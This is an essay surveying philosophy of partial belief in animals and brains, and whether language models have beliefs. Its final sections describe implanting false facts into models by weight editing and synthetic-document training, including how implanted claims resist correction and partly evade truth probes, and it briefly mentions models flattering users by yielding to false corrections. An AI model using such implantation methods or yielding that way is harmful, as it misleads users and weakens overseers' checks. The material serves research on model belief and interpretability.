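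Dennett also denies that people's own thoughts always have a definite meaning. He imagines a tribe with the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane. They then come across acetylene, a similar gas, and call it "glug" too. They are wrong if "glug" means only methane, but not if it means any gas of this sort. Dennett thinks that before they learn some chemistry, there may be no answer as to which it means.

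None of this shows that the coin-testing device half believes that it has a quarter. A state can have an unclear meaning without being partly a belief, as an ambiguous road sign does. But it does weaken Searle's version of the argument, because if people don't have original intentionality either, lacking it can't prevent a machine from having beliefs. Anyone who still finds it obvious that people have original intentionality can accept everything Dennett says about the coins and keep Searle's version, but will still have difficulty explaining how evolution produced that intentionality.

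### Can part of a brain believe something?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker make a different objection in their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*. They argue that words such as "believes", "sees" and "decides" make sense only when applied to a whole animal. They call the mistake of applying them to the animal's brain the "mereological fallacy", from the Greek word for "part". On their view, saying that a brain is angry is like saying that a brain weaves or builds. They credit Anthony Kenny with noticing a similar mistake in 1971 and take their inspiration from Aristotle.

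*Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (Schaal, 2005) concludes that neuroscientists still largely think like dualists, even though they identify the mind with the workings of the brain. Descartes said that the soul thinks and perceives, and many neuroscientists now say the same about the brain.

Bennett and Hacker think it makes no sense to score a brain part for believing, whereas Searle would give it a score of zero. In the same way, the number 7 is neither heavy nor light. If "This group of neurons believes that there is a door ahead" makes no sense, adding "sorta" won't help, just as "The number 7 is sorta heavy" makes no more sense than "The number 7 is heavy".

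Bennett, Hacker and colleagues (2007) debate this with Dennett and Searle in *Neuroscience and Philosophy*. The accusation annoyed Dennett. According to Metapsychology's review of the debate, he pointed out that he had helped develop the same criticism and had used it against his own opponents.

Dennett agrees that it is a mistake to say part of a brain has beliefs in the full sense. But he thinks parts can have simpler versions of beliefs. He compares a part that detects an open door with the child who sort of believes that her father is a doctor. Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, describes this as applying the intentional stance to the brain and attributing simpler and simpler psychological states to it. This is the same method as dividing a clever homunculus into a committee of less clever ones.

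The comparison with the child doesn't answer Bennett and Hacker. The child is a whole living person, so they can agree that she sort of believes her father is a doctor and still maintain that it makes no sense to say this about part of a brain.

Dennett's other reply is more helpful. Bennett and Hacker think that philosophers study what makes sense and scientists study what is true. As *Do Brains Think?* reports, Dennett asks whether answers to questions about our concepts aren't also true or false. If they are, we need evidence that "believes" can't apply to parts, because some words apply to both wholes and parts. For example, a man and his hand can both be warm, but only the man can be married. Whether "believes" is more like "warm" or "married" may depend partly on what scientists find out about brains.

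We might also let neuroscientists say loosely that a brain "believes" something. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* asks why this can't be a harmless metaphor. But it also gives the example of the neuroscientist Semir Zeki, who argued that neuroscientists should solve the philosophical problems of knowledge because acquiring knowledge is a basic function of the brain. Someone who draws this conclusion is no longer using a harmless metaphor.

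Two other works question whether Bennett and Hacker describe the mistake correctly. *Behind the Mereological Fallacy* (2012) points out that a brain is part of a human body but not clearly part of a person. *The Nonsense View* argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards, and adds that neuroscientists who know about the criticism don't accept it.

Bennett and Hacker also rely on Wittgenstein's remark that we can apply psychological words only to a living human being and to what "resembles (behaves like)" one. This excludes a group of neurons, which doesn't behave like a person in any ordinary sense. But resemblance comes in degrees. A chimpanzee behaves more like a person than a fish does, and a fish more than a sponge does. So their test leaves room for borderline cases among whole animals, and perhaps among robots too. It supports a ban on saying that parts of brains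 believe things, but not the more general claim that nothing comes close to having a belief.

### Frogs that miss their dinner

Frogs catch flies with their tongues, and a frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. We could say that the frog's eye wrongly signalled that there was a fly. We could also say that it correctly signalled that something small and dark was moving, and that the mistake happened later. Dennett thinks that we should choose by asking what the eye is for, and that there may be no single right answer.

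Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would reject both descriptions. On their view, the frog has failed to get food, but it hasn't represented anything falsely. *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* (Slors 2015) discusses a related proposal by Hutto and Glenda Satne. Natural selection has shaped frogs to respond to flies, so a frog's response is directed at flies whether or not anyone describes it that way. Hutto and Satne call this basic directedness "ur-intentionality". It has no content that could be true or false, because feeding successfully isn't the same as being right about something.

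Hutto and Myin hold that tracking can keep improving without ever becoming content. A tree's rings track its age, because it gets a new one most years, but the tree can't be wrong about how old it is. A frog that never snapped at pellets would track flies more accurately than other frogs do, but on Hutto and Myin's view there would still be nothing that it takes to be true.

According to Raleigh's *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Hutto and Myin accept that language users have thoughts with content, because language users take part in practices with public symbols and shared standards of correctness. But they think nobody has explained how to get content out of information that has none. They call this the "Hard Problem of Content".

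This version is a good reply to anyone who measures belief by how accurately an animal registers its surroundings. Starzak and Newen look instead at how many ways a rat can combine and use what it knows about arm 7. The reply has less force against their view, because even a frog that tracks flies perfectly can respond to them in only one way.

Hutto and Satne also need to explain how our ancestors came to have thoughts with content. As Slors describes their proposal, cultural evolution turned creatures with only ur-intentionality into people whose practices gradually came to involve concepts such as belief. If so, some of our ancestors presumably took part in some of these practices but not others. Hutto and Satne would then need to say something about what those ancestors thought, and they face the same problem as Davidson, who said we have no good vocabulary for the steps in between.

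Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie agree with Hutto and Satne that we need a weaker kind of intentionality to explain the kind that people's beliefs have. But they think intentionality without any content is too weak for this, so they suggest a kind that is stronger than the frog's and weaker than ours.

Maps illustrate what an intermediate kind might be like. A map contains no sentences, but it can be right about most of a town and wrong about one street. If a rat has something like a map of its maze, the rat can be wrong about where the chocolate is. Hutto and Satne don't credit the frog with that ability. But the rat might still be unable to think that there is no chocolate in arm 7, or that there is chocolate in arm 7 or arm 2, because "no" and "or" are hard to draw on a map.

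O'Brien and Opie's proposal weakens the claim that nothing lies between tracking and full content, because if animals have states like this, there is a third possibility. But it would take a further argument to show that the rat's state is partly a belief. It might be a complete state of a different kind, as a map is compared with a sentence, or as acceptance is compared with belief on van Fraassen's view.

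Raleigh answers Hutto and Myin in another way. He points out that if social practices are the original source of content, other things can still derive content from them. Printed sentences have content because of how people use them. When we explain how a pocket calculator works, we say that one part subtracts and another carries the one. A copy of the calculator that formed by chance in outer space might not represent any numbers. But Raleigh sees no reason to think that the content of the calculator's parts, or of parts of a brain, must be less genuine just because it is derived.

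Even if he is right, this supports only part of what Dennett says. A shopping list has a definite content, but it doesn't believe that we need milk. So a part of a brain could have content without coming close to having a belief.

Veit argues only that a more radical possibility deserves more attention than it gets, namely that nothing has content, including people's thoughts and sentences. Most philosophers find this incoherent or nearly so. If it were true, a frog couldn't fall short of us by lacking content, because we would lack it too.

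### Belief and experience

The last version of the argument starts from the premise that only conscious beings can have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* explains that a state is conscious, in the relevant sense, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone feels pain or sees a colour. The other premise is that there either is something it is like to be a given creature or there isn't. So a creature or machine with no experience can't be partway to having a belief.

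Searle wrote in 1979 that he thought only beings capable of conscious states could have states that are about anything, though he admitted he didn't know how to demonstrate this. Strawson ties consciousness and content together more closely in *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, where he holds that there is a sense in which all mental states with content are experiential.

One difficulty is that Ruth still believes there is beer in the fridge when she is asleep and not dreaming. Searle allows for this, since he thinks that states we aren't aware of can also be about things. But then the requirement is only that the believer be capable of experience, and a person who is clearly conscious can still be in between believing and not believing that all races are equally intelligent.

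Dennett rejects the requirement of consciousness altogether. He thinks consciousness is a late and sophisticated product of minds, and that thoughts can be about things without it. Schwitzgebel's account of belief falls somewhere in between. It treats experiences as only one part of a belief's dispositional profile, so a robot with no experience could still match much of the rest. Whether the robot would have a partial belief or only a good imitation of one depends on how central the experiences are.

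Philosophers also disagree about whether experience must be either present or absent. In a borderline case, it would be neither quite true nor quite false that a creature has any experience. A creature that feels only a faint pain isn't a borderline case, because a faint pain is still definitely a pain. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have argued that there can't be borderline cases. Many people find this convincing because, when they try to imagine one, they imagine either a dim experience, which is still an experience, or no experience at all.

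Schwitzgebel thinks we shouldn't expect to be able to imagine a borderline case of consciousness, because imagining what it is like to be a creature already supposes that there is something it is like. He argues that unless everything is conscious or only people are, there must be either borderline cases or a sudden jump between a creature with no experience and an almost identical one that is conscious. He finds borderline cases more plausible. If he is right, experience isn't all-or-nothing, as being even is, and the third step of the argument fails for this version as well.

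If there is a sudden jump, the argument is stronger, because a brain might then be one tiny change away from having any experience, just as water a tenth of a degree above freezing is close to becoming ice but has no ice in it. If belief also requires experience, such a brain would be close to becoming a believer, and might even do most of what a believer does, but it wouldn't yet believe anything to any degree.

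## Do language models have beliefs, partial beliefs or none?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts which word is likely to come next. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of calculation, which move information from earlier words to later ones. It then gives every possible next word a probability. For "New Orleans is in", an example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), the probability should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". To write a longer text, the model adds a likely word and repeats the process. Engineers train a model by having it predict the next word in huge amounts of text and adjusting it slightly each time. Then people rate its answers, and the engineers adjust it to produce more answers like the ones people preferred.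 Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are models that have gone through both stages.

When asked for the capital of Spain, Claude answers "Madrid". Does it believe that Madrid is the capital? Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that some people claim that models have beliefs and others dismiss the idea just as forcefully. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the two sides inflationists and deflationists, but adds that most writers argue about one mental capacity at a time. A third possible view is that Claude partly believes it, and the main accounts of belief differ over what that would mean.

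### A profile without the experiences

Schwitzgebel calls his account of belief superficial because it leaves out the mechanism behind a dispositional profile. Claude matches much of the profile for believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain. It will say so, correct a user who thinks the capital is Barcelona, and tell someone who wants to visit the capital to book a flight to Madrid. But if Claude has no experiences, it never feels surprised to read that the capital is Barcelona. It would then have the behavioural and cognitive dispositions but none of the phenomenal ones.

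The partial matches that Schwitzgebel finds in people are limited to particular beliefs. Juliet is in between on racial equality but fully believes that she teaches philosophy. Claude, by contrast, would lack the experiential part of the profile for everything it might believe, from the capital of Spain to the sum of 2 and 2. Strawson's weather watchers lack only the behavioural part, and Schwitzgebel counts them as believers. So one missing part can't be enough to rule Claude out, though Schwitzgebel could say that experiences matter more than behaviour.

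### From a bare model to a robot

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, is more cautious. In *Talking about Large Language Models*, he argues that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but keeping track of what was true helped them do that. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict the next word.

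But Shanahan doesn't give the same answer for every system with a language model in it. He considers a series of them:

- a bare model, which only continues a text
- a chatbot, which someone has built around a model so that it can hold a conversation
- a system that can look things up in outside sources
- a system that also takes in images
- a robot that uses a model to decide what to do

The further along the series a system is, the fewer caveats we need when we say it believes something. Shanahan's reason is that a believer must be able to change its mind in response to evidence from the world. A robot with a camera can open the fridge to check whether there is beer inside, which a bare model can't do.

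This is much like Dennett's story of the improved thermostat, except that Shanahan is discussing how carefully we should talk, not what a system's states come to be about. We might need fewer caveats for later systems because they believe more fully, or because they are more likely to be believers at all. Someone who thinks belief is all or nothing can accept the second explanation.

### Prediction and quasi-belief

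For an interpretationist, Claude has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts and explains what it does. Nobody has to find a particular group of artificial neurons that stores each belief, or show that Claude is conscious. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman are among the philosophers who take this approach. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives it some support and reports that the outputs of more capable models are generally easier to predict from the beliefs one infers.

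Interpretationists can allow for partial belief, since predictions can succeed more or less often. A model could also meet one requirement for belief and not another. Goldstein and Levinstein find robust evidence that models represent the world internally, but think it is still open whether models have the dispositions to act that belief requires. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

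The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a way to set this dispute aside. He says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as belief under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Interpretationists say the same about belief itself, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so people who reject interpretationism can use it too.

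Using the term "quasi-belief", two programmers can ask whether Claude quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows. The answer matters because the code has to run, and they can find it without first agreeing on whether Claude has a mind. But the term doesn't settle whether Claude really believes that the code is for Linux, or show that Claude is much like a person. Congdon (2025) reports in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a map, whose behaviour we can interpret as belief about the size of a flat.

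Unlike Dennett's "sorta", Chalmers's "quasi" doesn't mean that something is missing. Ruth has a quasi-belief that there is beer in the fridge, because we can interpret her behaviour that way, and she also fully believes it. So the claim that Claude has *only* quasi-beliefs needs a separate argument that it has no real ones.

Congdon thinks the term covers too much to be useful. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, might quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, but he feels that a modern model differs from ELIZA in more than degree. Chalmers can answer that attributing desires to ELIZA soon stops helping us predict what it does, while we can attribute thousands of quasi-beliefs to Claude. But that is a difference of degree, and Congdon wants to know whether there is also a difference in kind.

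### From one answer to a whole mind

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT and similar systems have minds much like ours. Applied to Claude's answer about Spain, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Claude understands the question and answers it correctly.
2. Anything that reliably answers questions about a topic correctly knows things about that topic.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
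4. Answering is an action, anything that acts has intentions, and anything with intentions has goals.
5. So Claude has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals.

Cappelen and Dever call the links in steps 2 to 4 "holistic". Davidson used links like these to argue that a dog has no beliefs at all, because it lacks so much of the network. Cappelen and Dever instead argue from one mental capacity that Claude seems to have to all the rest.

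Cappelen and Dever also claim a weaker link between capacities than Davidson does. They don't say whether a belief could exist on its own, only that each capacity is strong evidence for the next. They point out that even Fodor could accept this, since he might think a mind with a single belief is possible without expecting ever to meet one.

They imagine a man called Adam who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows what the capital is. They reply that we usually find out what people know from their answers, which is why teachers set tests. They add that if Claude knows nothing about geography, its correct answers look like an unexplained fluke, and Adam has no reason to ask it about the capital of Portugal.

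This reply is less convincing if Adam has another explanation. He might say that training gave Claude reliable information about capitals, which produces correct answers but isn't knowledge. He would then expect Claude to be right about Portugal too. Schwitzgebel and Myers-Schulz also give a reason to doubt step 3. They argue that people can know something that they at most in-between believe, so Claude might know that Madrid is the capital without fully believing it.

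Because each link is only evidence, the conclusion also becomes less certain with each further link. Suppose each link holds for nine out of ten systems like Claude, whether or not the other links do. Going from answering to action, then to intentions and then to goals takes three links, and the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the capacities support each other, so finding some of them makes the others more likely.

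Critics can argue in the opposite direction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, Claude's "Madrid" has no literal meaning, and it is hard to see how it could be an answer. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) disagrees with them about meaning, and shares Cappelen and Dever's view that philosophers have built human characteristics into traditional accounts of language and mind.

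So we can't tell from the links between mental capacities which claim to start from. Someone sure that Claude answers questions will conclude that it has intentions, and someone sure that it has no intentions will conclude that it doesn't answer questions. Both assume that each capacity is either present or absent. If a system clearly had some of the capacities and had others only in part, it would be more natural to give up that assumption than to insist that the system has all of them or none.

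### Does Claude roughly answer questions?

Cappelen and Dever don't think people are just speaking loosely when they say that Claude answered them, as they are when they say that dinner will be ready in an hour. Someone who complains that her fridge is angry with her will take it back if a friend asks whether fridges can be angry. But someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it, and add that it gave her several routes.

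They also point out that nobody says "Claude roughly answered my question" to mean that Claude did something a bit like answering. And they ask how close something must come to answering before we can loosely call it an answer. A time ten minutes off an hour is closer to an hour than one twenty minutes off, but there is no natural scale for how close something comes to being an answer. If Claude can't perform intentional actions, they say, its words may be less like an answer than a person's reply of "Why do you want to know?", which nobody would call an answer.

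This also challenges Dennett, because "sorta" works much like "roughly". But a partial belief doesn't need a scale of this kind. Anna and Bert each match part of a profile, even though we learn little by scoring them. People also say that the girl sort of believes that her father is a doctor, so "believes" may be open to qualification even if "answers" isn't.

The first step of Cappelen and Dever's argument also needs support. They say that people are well over 99% accurate at telling what has a mind, because hardly anyone treats a person as mindless or a refrigerator as a thinker. But people and refrigerators are the easy cases. Until recently, almost everything that could keep up a long conversation was a person, so attributing minds to whatever converses would have been just as accurate. We can therefore infer little from this record about how well people judge a new kind of thing that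 converses without being a person, and even less about borderline cases, where there may be no right answer.

### One set of beliefs or many?

Even someone who accepts the holistic links might doubt that Claude's apparent beliefs fit together well enough. Congdon points out that if he tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs invert at once. He concludes that we have found a prediction that depends heavily on context, not a psychological state. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda (2025) raise the related doubt that what a model seems committed to may shift too much with context to form one system of beliefs.

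The example of a model playing a villain is weak on its own. An actor playing Macbeth says that he has murdered the king without believing it, and he keeps his ordinary beliefs while he performs. A model playing a villain might likewise keep track of what is true while producing false sentences.

How a model responds to correction is a better test. Cappelen and Dever describe an exchange in which ChatGPT names John McDowell as the author of *The Varieties of Reference*. When told that Gareth Evans wrote the book, it admits its mistake, thanks the user and changes its answer. Cappelen and Dever take this as a sign that it can learn from others. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the later stage of training also makes models better at telling people what they want to hear. We would need to know whether ChatGPT gives way just as easily when someone then tells it, falsely, that McDowell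 wrote the book. If it does, its agreement is weak evidence that it believes either claim.

Chalmers thinks language models are consistent enough for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to them, though they may lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they are too inconsistent. This reply is sensible because holists don't require perfect consistency. But we can make sense of O'Brien's people of Gullible only because we know why they contradict themselves. If Claude said one thing about a subject when asked politely and another when asked rudely, we would have no such explanation, and less reason to say it believed either.

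### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

One way to find out whether a model playing a villain has changed its mind is to look inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend this because the usual ways of measuring belief work badly on models. We can offer Ruth a bet on whether there is beer in the fridge, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read every number inside a model, and nobody can examine a brain that completely. They can feed some of these numbers to a probe, a smaller program that uses them alone to predict whether the model treats a sentence as true.

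Herrmann and Levinstein also argued in 2024 that models show too little behaviour for us to judge whether they have beliefs, since they only produce text and don't make long-term plans. This is less true of systems that can act on other computers. Congdon mentions a recent case in which Claude sent appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

They set four conditions that a representation inside a model must meet to count as belief-like:

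| Condition | What it requires | How a model might meet it only in part |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation mostly marks true sentences as true, on subjects where the model should know the answer | It does well on cities but makes mistakes about animals |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent and doesn't change when someone rephrases a sentence | It treats "Seven is larger than two" as true but is unsure about "Two is smaller than seven" |
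| Uniformity | It takes the same form across different subjects | It takes one form for cities and a slightly different one for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it in working out what to say | It affects answers to direct questions but not the advice the model gives |

Each condition rules out something that the others would allow. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but none of their sentences contained "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Guessing would get about 50% right, so the probes hadn't found a representation of truth in general.

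Coherence isn't enough either. What most people in the West believe may be nearly as consistent as what is true, so a coherent representation could be tracking popular opinion rather than the truth. A probe could also pick up something accurate and coherent that plays no part in what the model says, which is why there is a condition of use. If a model relies on a belief that umbrellas keep people dry, switching that belief off should make it worse at advising someone going out in the rain.

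Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four conditions as matters of degree. People aren't perfectly coherent, but they are coherent enough that it's useful to describe them as having beliefs, and it would be unfair to ask more of a model. The conditions are also meant to help researchers predict and explain what a model does. A representation that works for most topics helps more than one that works for a few, so the better a representation meets the conditions, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. If nothing in a model came close to meeting them, Herrmann and Levinstein think it wouldn't be very useful to say that the model had beliefs.

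Dennett asks how far a girl believes one particular thing, that her father is a doctor, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein ask how belief-like a model's whole way of representing truth is. The difference is clearest when we consider accuracy. A single false belief is still fully a belief. Ruth, for example, fully believes that there is beer in the fridge even if her flatmate has drunk it. But if most of what a representation marked as true were false, there would be little reason to think it represented truth.

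One of the conditions, uniformity, also depends partly on the observer. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a representation that looks scattered with today's methods might look uniform with better ones. A model could therefore come to meet the condition more fully without changing. They accept this because they want conditions that are useful to researchers. But someone who thinks that having a belief is like having a virus will say that uniformity measures how easily we can find a model's beliefs, not how fully the model has them.

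### Who would the believer be?

When Ruth believes something, nobody needs to ask which Ruth does. With Claude, it isn't obvious what the believer would be. Congdon lists four candidates that Chalmers considers:

- The model itself is a large set of numbers, which do nothing until a computer runs them.
- A particular computer serves many users at once, and one user's conversation can move from one computer to another.
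- A "virtual instance" is one running copy of the model, however many computers it uses. But a company can switch to another model in the middle of a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.
- A "thread" is the series of such copies that produce a conversation, each of which receives everything said so far from the one before.

Chalmers favours the thread. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to a shopping cart on a website, which may not be on any single computer but is still there when the customer returns. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects this move, which he associates with Derek Parfit's view of what makes someone the same person over time.

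A persona is another candidate for the holder of beliefs. Engineers train a model to speak as a helpful assistant, but a user can get it to speak as a villain. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) suggests that such a system may be playing a range of characters at once. A commenter on pauldfr's blog thinks that people talk about personas because they are trying to find one set of beliefs for the whole model, when they should be attributing beliefs to a separate agent in each conversation. According to *One reason why we might be especially uncertain about AI*, Birch also discusses the opposite possibility, that one lasting conscious subject underlies all the characters.

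Whether we find any partial beliefs depends on whether we count the model as the believer or each conversation's thread as a separate believer. Suppose people ask a model in a hundred separate conversations whether Homer was a single person, and it firmly answers yes in sixty and no in forty. If the model is the believer, this looks like in-between believing. But if each thread is a believer, there may be sixty who think Homer was one person, forty who think he wasn't, and nobody in between. Neither description implies 60% confidence, because a model with that level of confidence would answer in all hundred conversations that Homer was probably one person.

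Treating each thread as a separate believer also answers part of the doubt about consistency. If Claude says one thing to Ruth and the opposite to her flatmate, two believers would be disagreeing, rather than one contradicting itself. The two threads would still share most of their beliefs because they use the same model. Both could believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, while only one might believe that Ruth's flight leaves at nine. Each thread would therefore have, from its first word, the other beliefs that holists say any belief requires, whereas a child acquires hers over years.

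But a thread can change abruptly too. Congdon describes telling a chatbot to stop talking and behave like a program that runs computer code. The thread continues, but hardly anything remains of the user's earlier conversation partner. He also points out that some models use different parts of their network for different words, and that one could in principle switch between two models at every word and still get sensible text. He therefore suggests that if threads exist at all, they last only as long as it takes to produce one word. A believer that lasted for one word could never change its mind or carry out a plan, so it would have very little of any dispositional profile.

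## Can a single belief be inserted into a language model?

All of a model's conversations use the same set of numbers, so researchers who change those numbers change what the model tells everybody. This lets them attempt what Dennett's surgeon did when she inserted a belief about a brother in Cleveland into her patient's brain. Researchers call this knowledge editing, and they usually do it to correct an error or update a fact without training a new model.

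If beliefs can exist in isolation, a good enough editing method might add one without changing the rest of the model. If holists are right, what researchers add will be a belief only if it connects with what the model already has. But a language model, like the surgeon's patient, already has a lot of information about brothers and Cleveland, so editing it can't show whether a mind could have just one belief.

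### Changing one stored fact

Most editing methods divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami", Messi is the subject, playing for a team is the relation, and Inter Miami is the object. An edit replaces only the object.

When a language model processes "Lionel Messi plays for", some of its layers take the numbers that represent Messi and add information about him. Researchers describe such a layer as a memory in which the subject is a key and the added information is a value. A method called ROME changes the layer's weights so that the same key produces a different value, such as another team. MEMIT changes many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to compute the changes.

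Researchers used to check mainly that an edited model gave the new answer, however they worded the question, and that unrelated facts hadn't changed. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) argued that this isn't enough. If Messi changes teams, he may also change leagues and move to another country, so the model's answers about those things should change too. The paper called these further changes "ripple effects" and tested for them with 4,000 edits.

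One of their examples resembles the surgeon's operation. The inserted claim is that the musician Prince has a sibling named Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows results from four of their six tests. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers from GPT-2, a 2019 model, averaged over all the edits they tried on it.

| Test | What should be true after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
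| Logical generalisation | Carminowe has Prince as a sibling | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | Carminowe's profession is the profession of a sibling of Prince | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince has the same mother as before | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

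The fifth test uses another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson for Prince, and edited models nearly always passed it. The sixth checks that the model still lists Prince's other siblings, such as Tyka Nelson. Across all six tests, average accuracy for the three methods ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model.

These scores are low even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked when they asked about the fact directly, and only questions that the model could answer before the edit. So when GPT-2 gave the wrong mother after an edit about a sibling, it had answered that question correctly before the edit.

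Dennett's list of outcomes doesn't include this one, which is equivalent to the patient saying that he has a brother in Cleveland but no longer being able to name his mother. In a sample of 200 ROME failures on GPT-2, the model gave the old answer in only 27%. It gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 31%, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the other 42%.

The results count against the idea that one belief can be replaced without affecting any others, but they don't show that holism is true. The damage to GPT-2's answers about Prince's mother may only mean that ROME is a clumsy tool, just as a surgeon with a shaky hand might destroy memories next to the one she meant to change. An atomist and a holist would also both expect the scores in the table. The atomist can say that GPT-2 acquired a complete belief about Carminowe that it couldn't use, and the holist will answer that something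 with so few of the right connections was never a belief about siblings.

The difference between famous and randomly chosen subjects fits holism better. When ROME edited GPT-J, a model about four times the size of the GPT-2 model in the table, GPT-J drew the right logical consequences 53.8% of the time for facts about randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% of the time for facts about famous ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that famous subjects are harder because the model has more facts about them that need to change.

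An average score of 40% across several edits doesn't show that a model partly holds each inserted belief. Suppose researchers make ten edits, ask ten questions about each, and get 40 correct answers out of 100. The model could have answered four questions correctly after every edit, or all ten correctly after four of the edits and none after the other six. Only the first pattern looks like partial belief. A critic of graded belief can therefore accept the scores and say that each edit either worked or didn't.

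A simpler method did better than any of these edits. Cohen and colleagues didn't change the model's parameters, but began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME. But someone can work out what would follow if Prince had another sibling without believing that he has one.

### Twenty-four false claims

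Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these two things apart in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, a later and much larger model from Meta. The claims were sorted into four grades by how plausible a model would find them before implantation.

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
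|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

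The researchers compared three methods. In the first, prompting, the model reads a set of instructions before each conversation. Claude wrote 20 persuasive versions of the instructions for each claim, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer editing method that also links a subject to a new object. In the third, another model wrote 40,000 documents per claim that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and the researchers trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents averaged about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 20 million tokens per claim.

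They use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They measured it in three ways, drawing partly on Dennett and on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief-like representations.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers asked for code to control a smart oven, for advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either. Prompting and training on documents both did well, except on practical tasks involving egregious claims, while AlphaEdit did badly. The documents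 were all in English, but the trained models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

The second is robustness. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%. They then told both models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. The model given only instructions now said, correctly, that the amendment had lost. The model trained on documents still said that the amendment had passed, even after several rounds of argument with another model.

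Longer reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers gave similar training to Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering, and encouraged it to look for contradictions in its knowledge. It seldom reversed its position partway through. In one case its reasoning included the common recommendation of 350°F for cakes, but it still settled on 450°F.

The third measure looked inside the model, using probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. Whether the researchers implanted a claim by prompting or by training on documents, the probes usually classified it as true and the original fact as false, though not for the most egregious claims. So a claim can pass this test even if the model gives it up as soon as someone asks it to think again.

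They also ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model in which they had implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones. They trained probes to pick out the false claims and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't been trained on. The probes identified most of the false claims. But among those the model had learned from documents, the probes missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

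This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the claims that the probes missed were the most plausible ones. The unedited model often gave the "false" answer about later events anyway. But the model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that a probe can pick out. The documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect the probes were partly detecting those.

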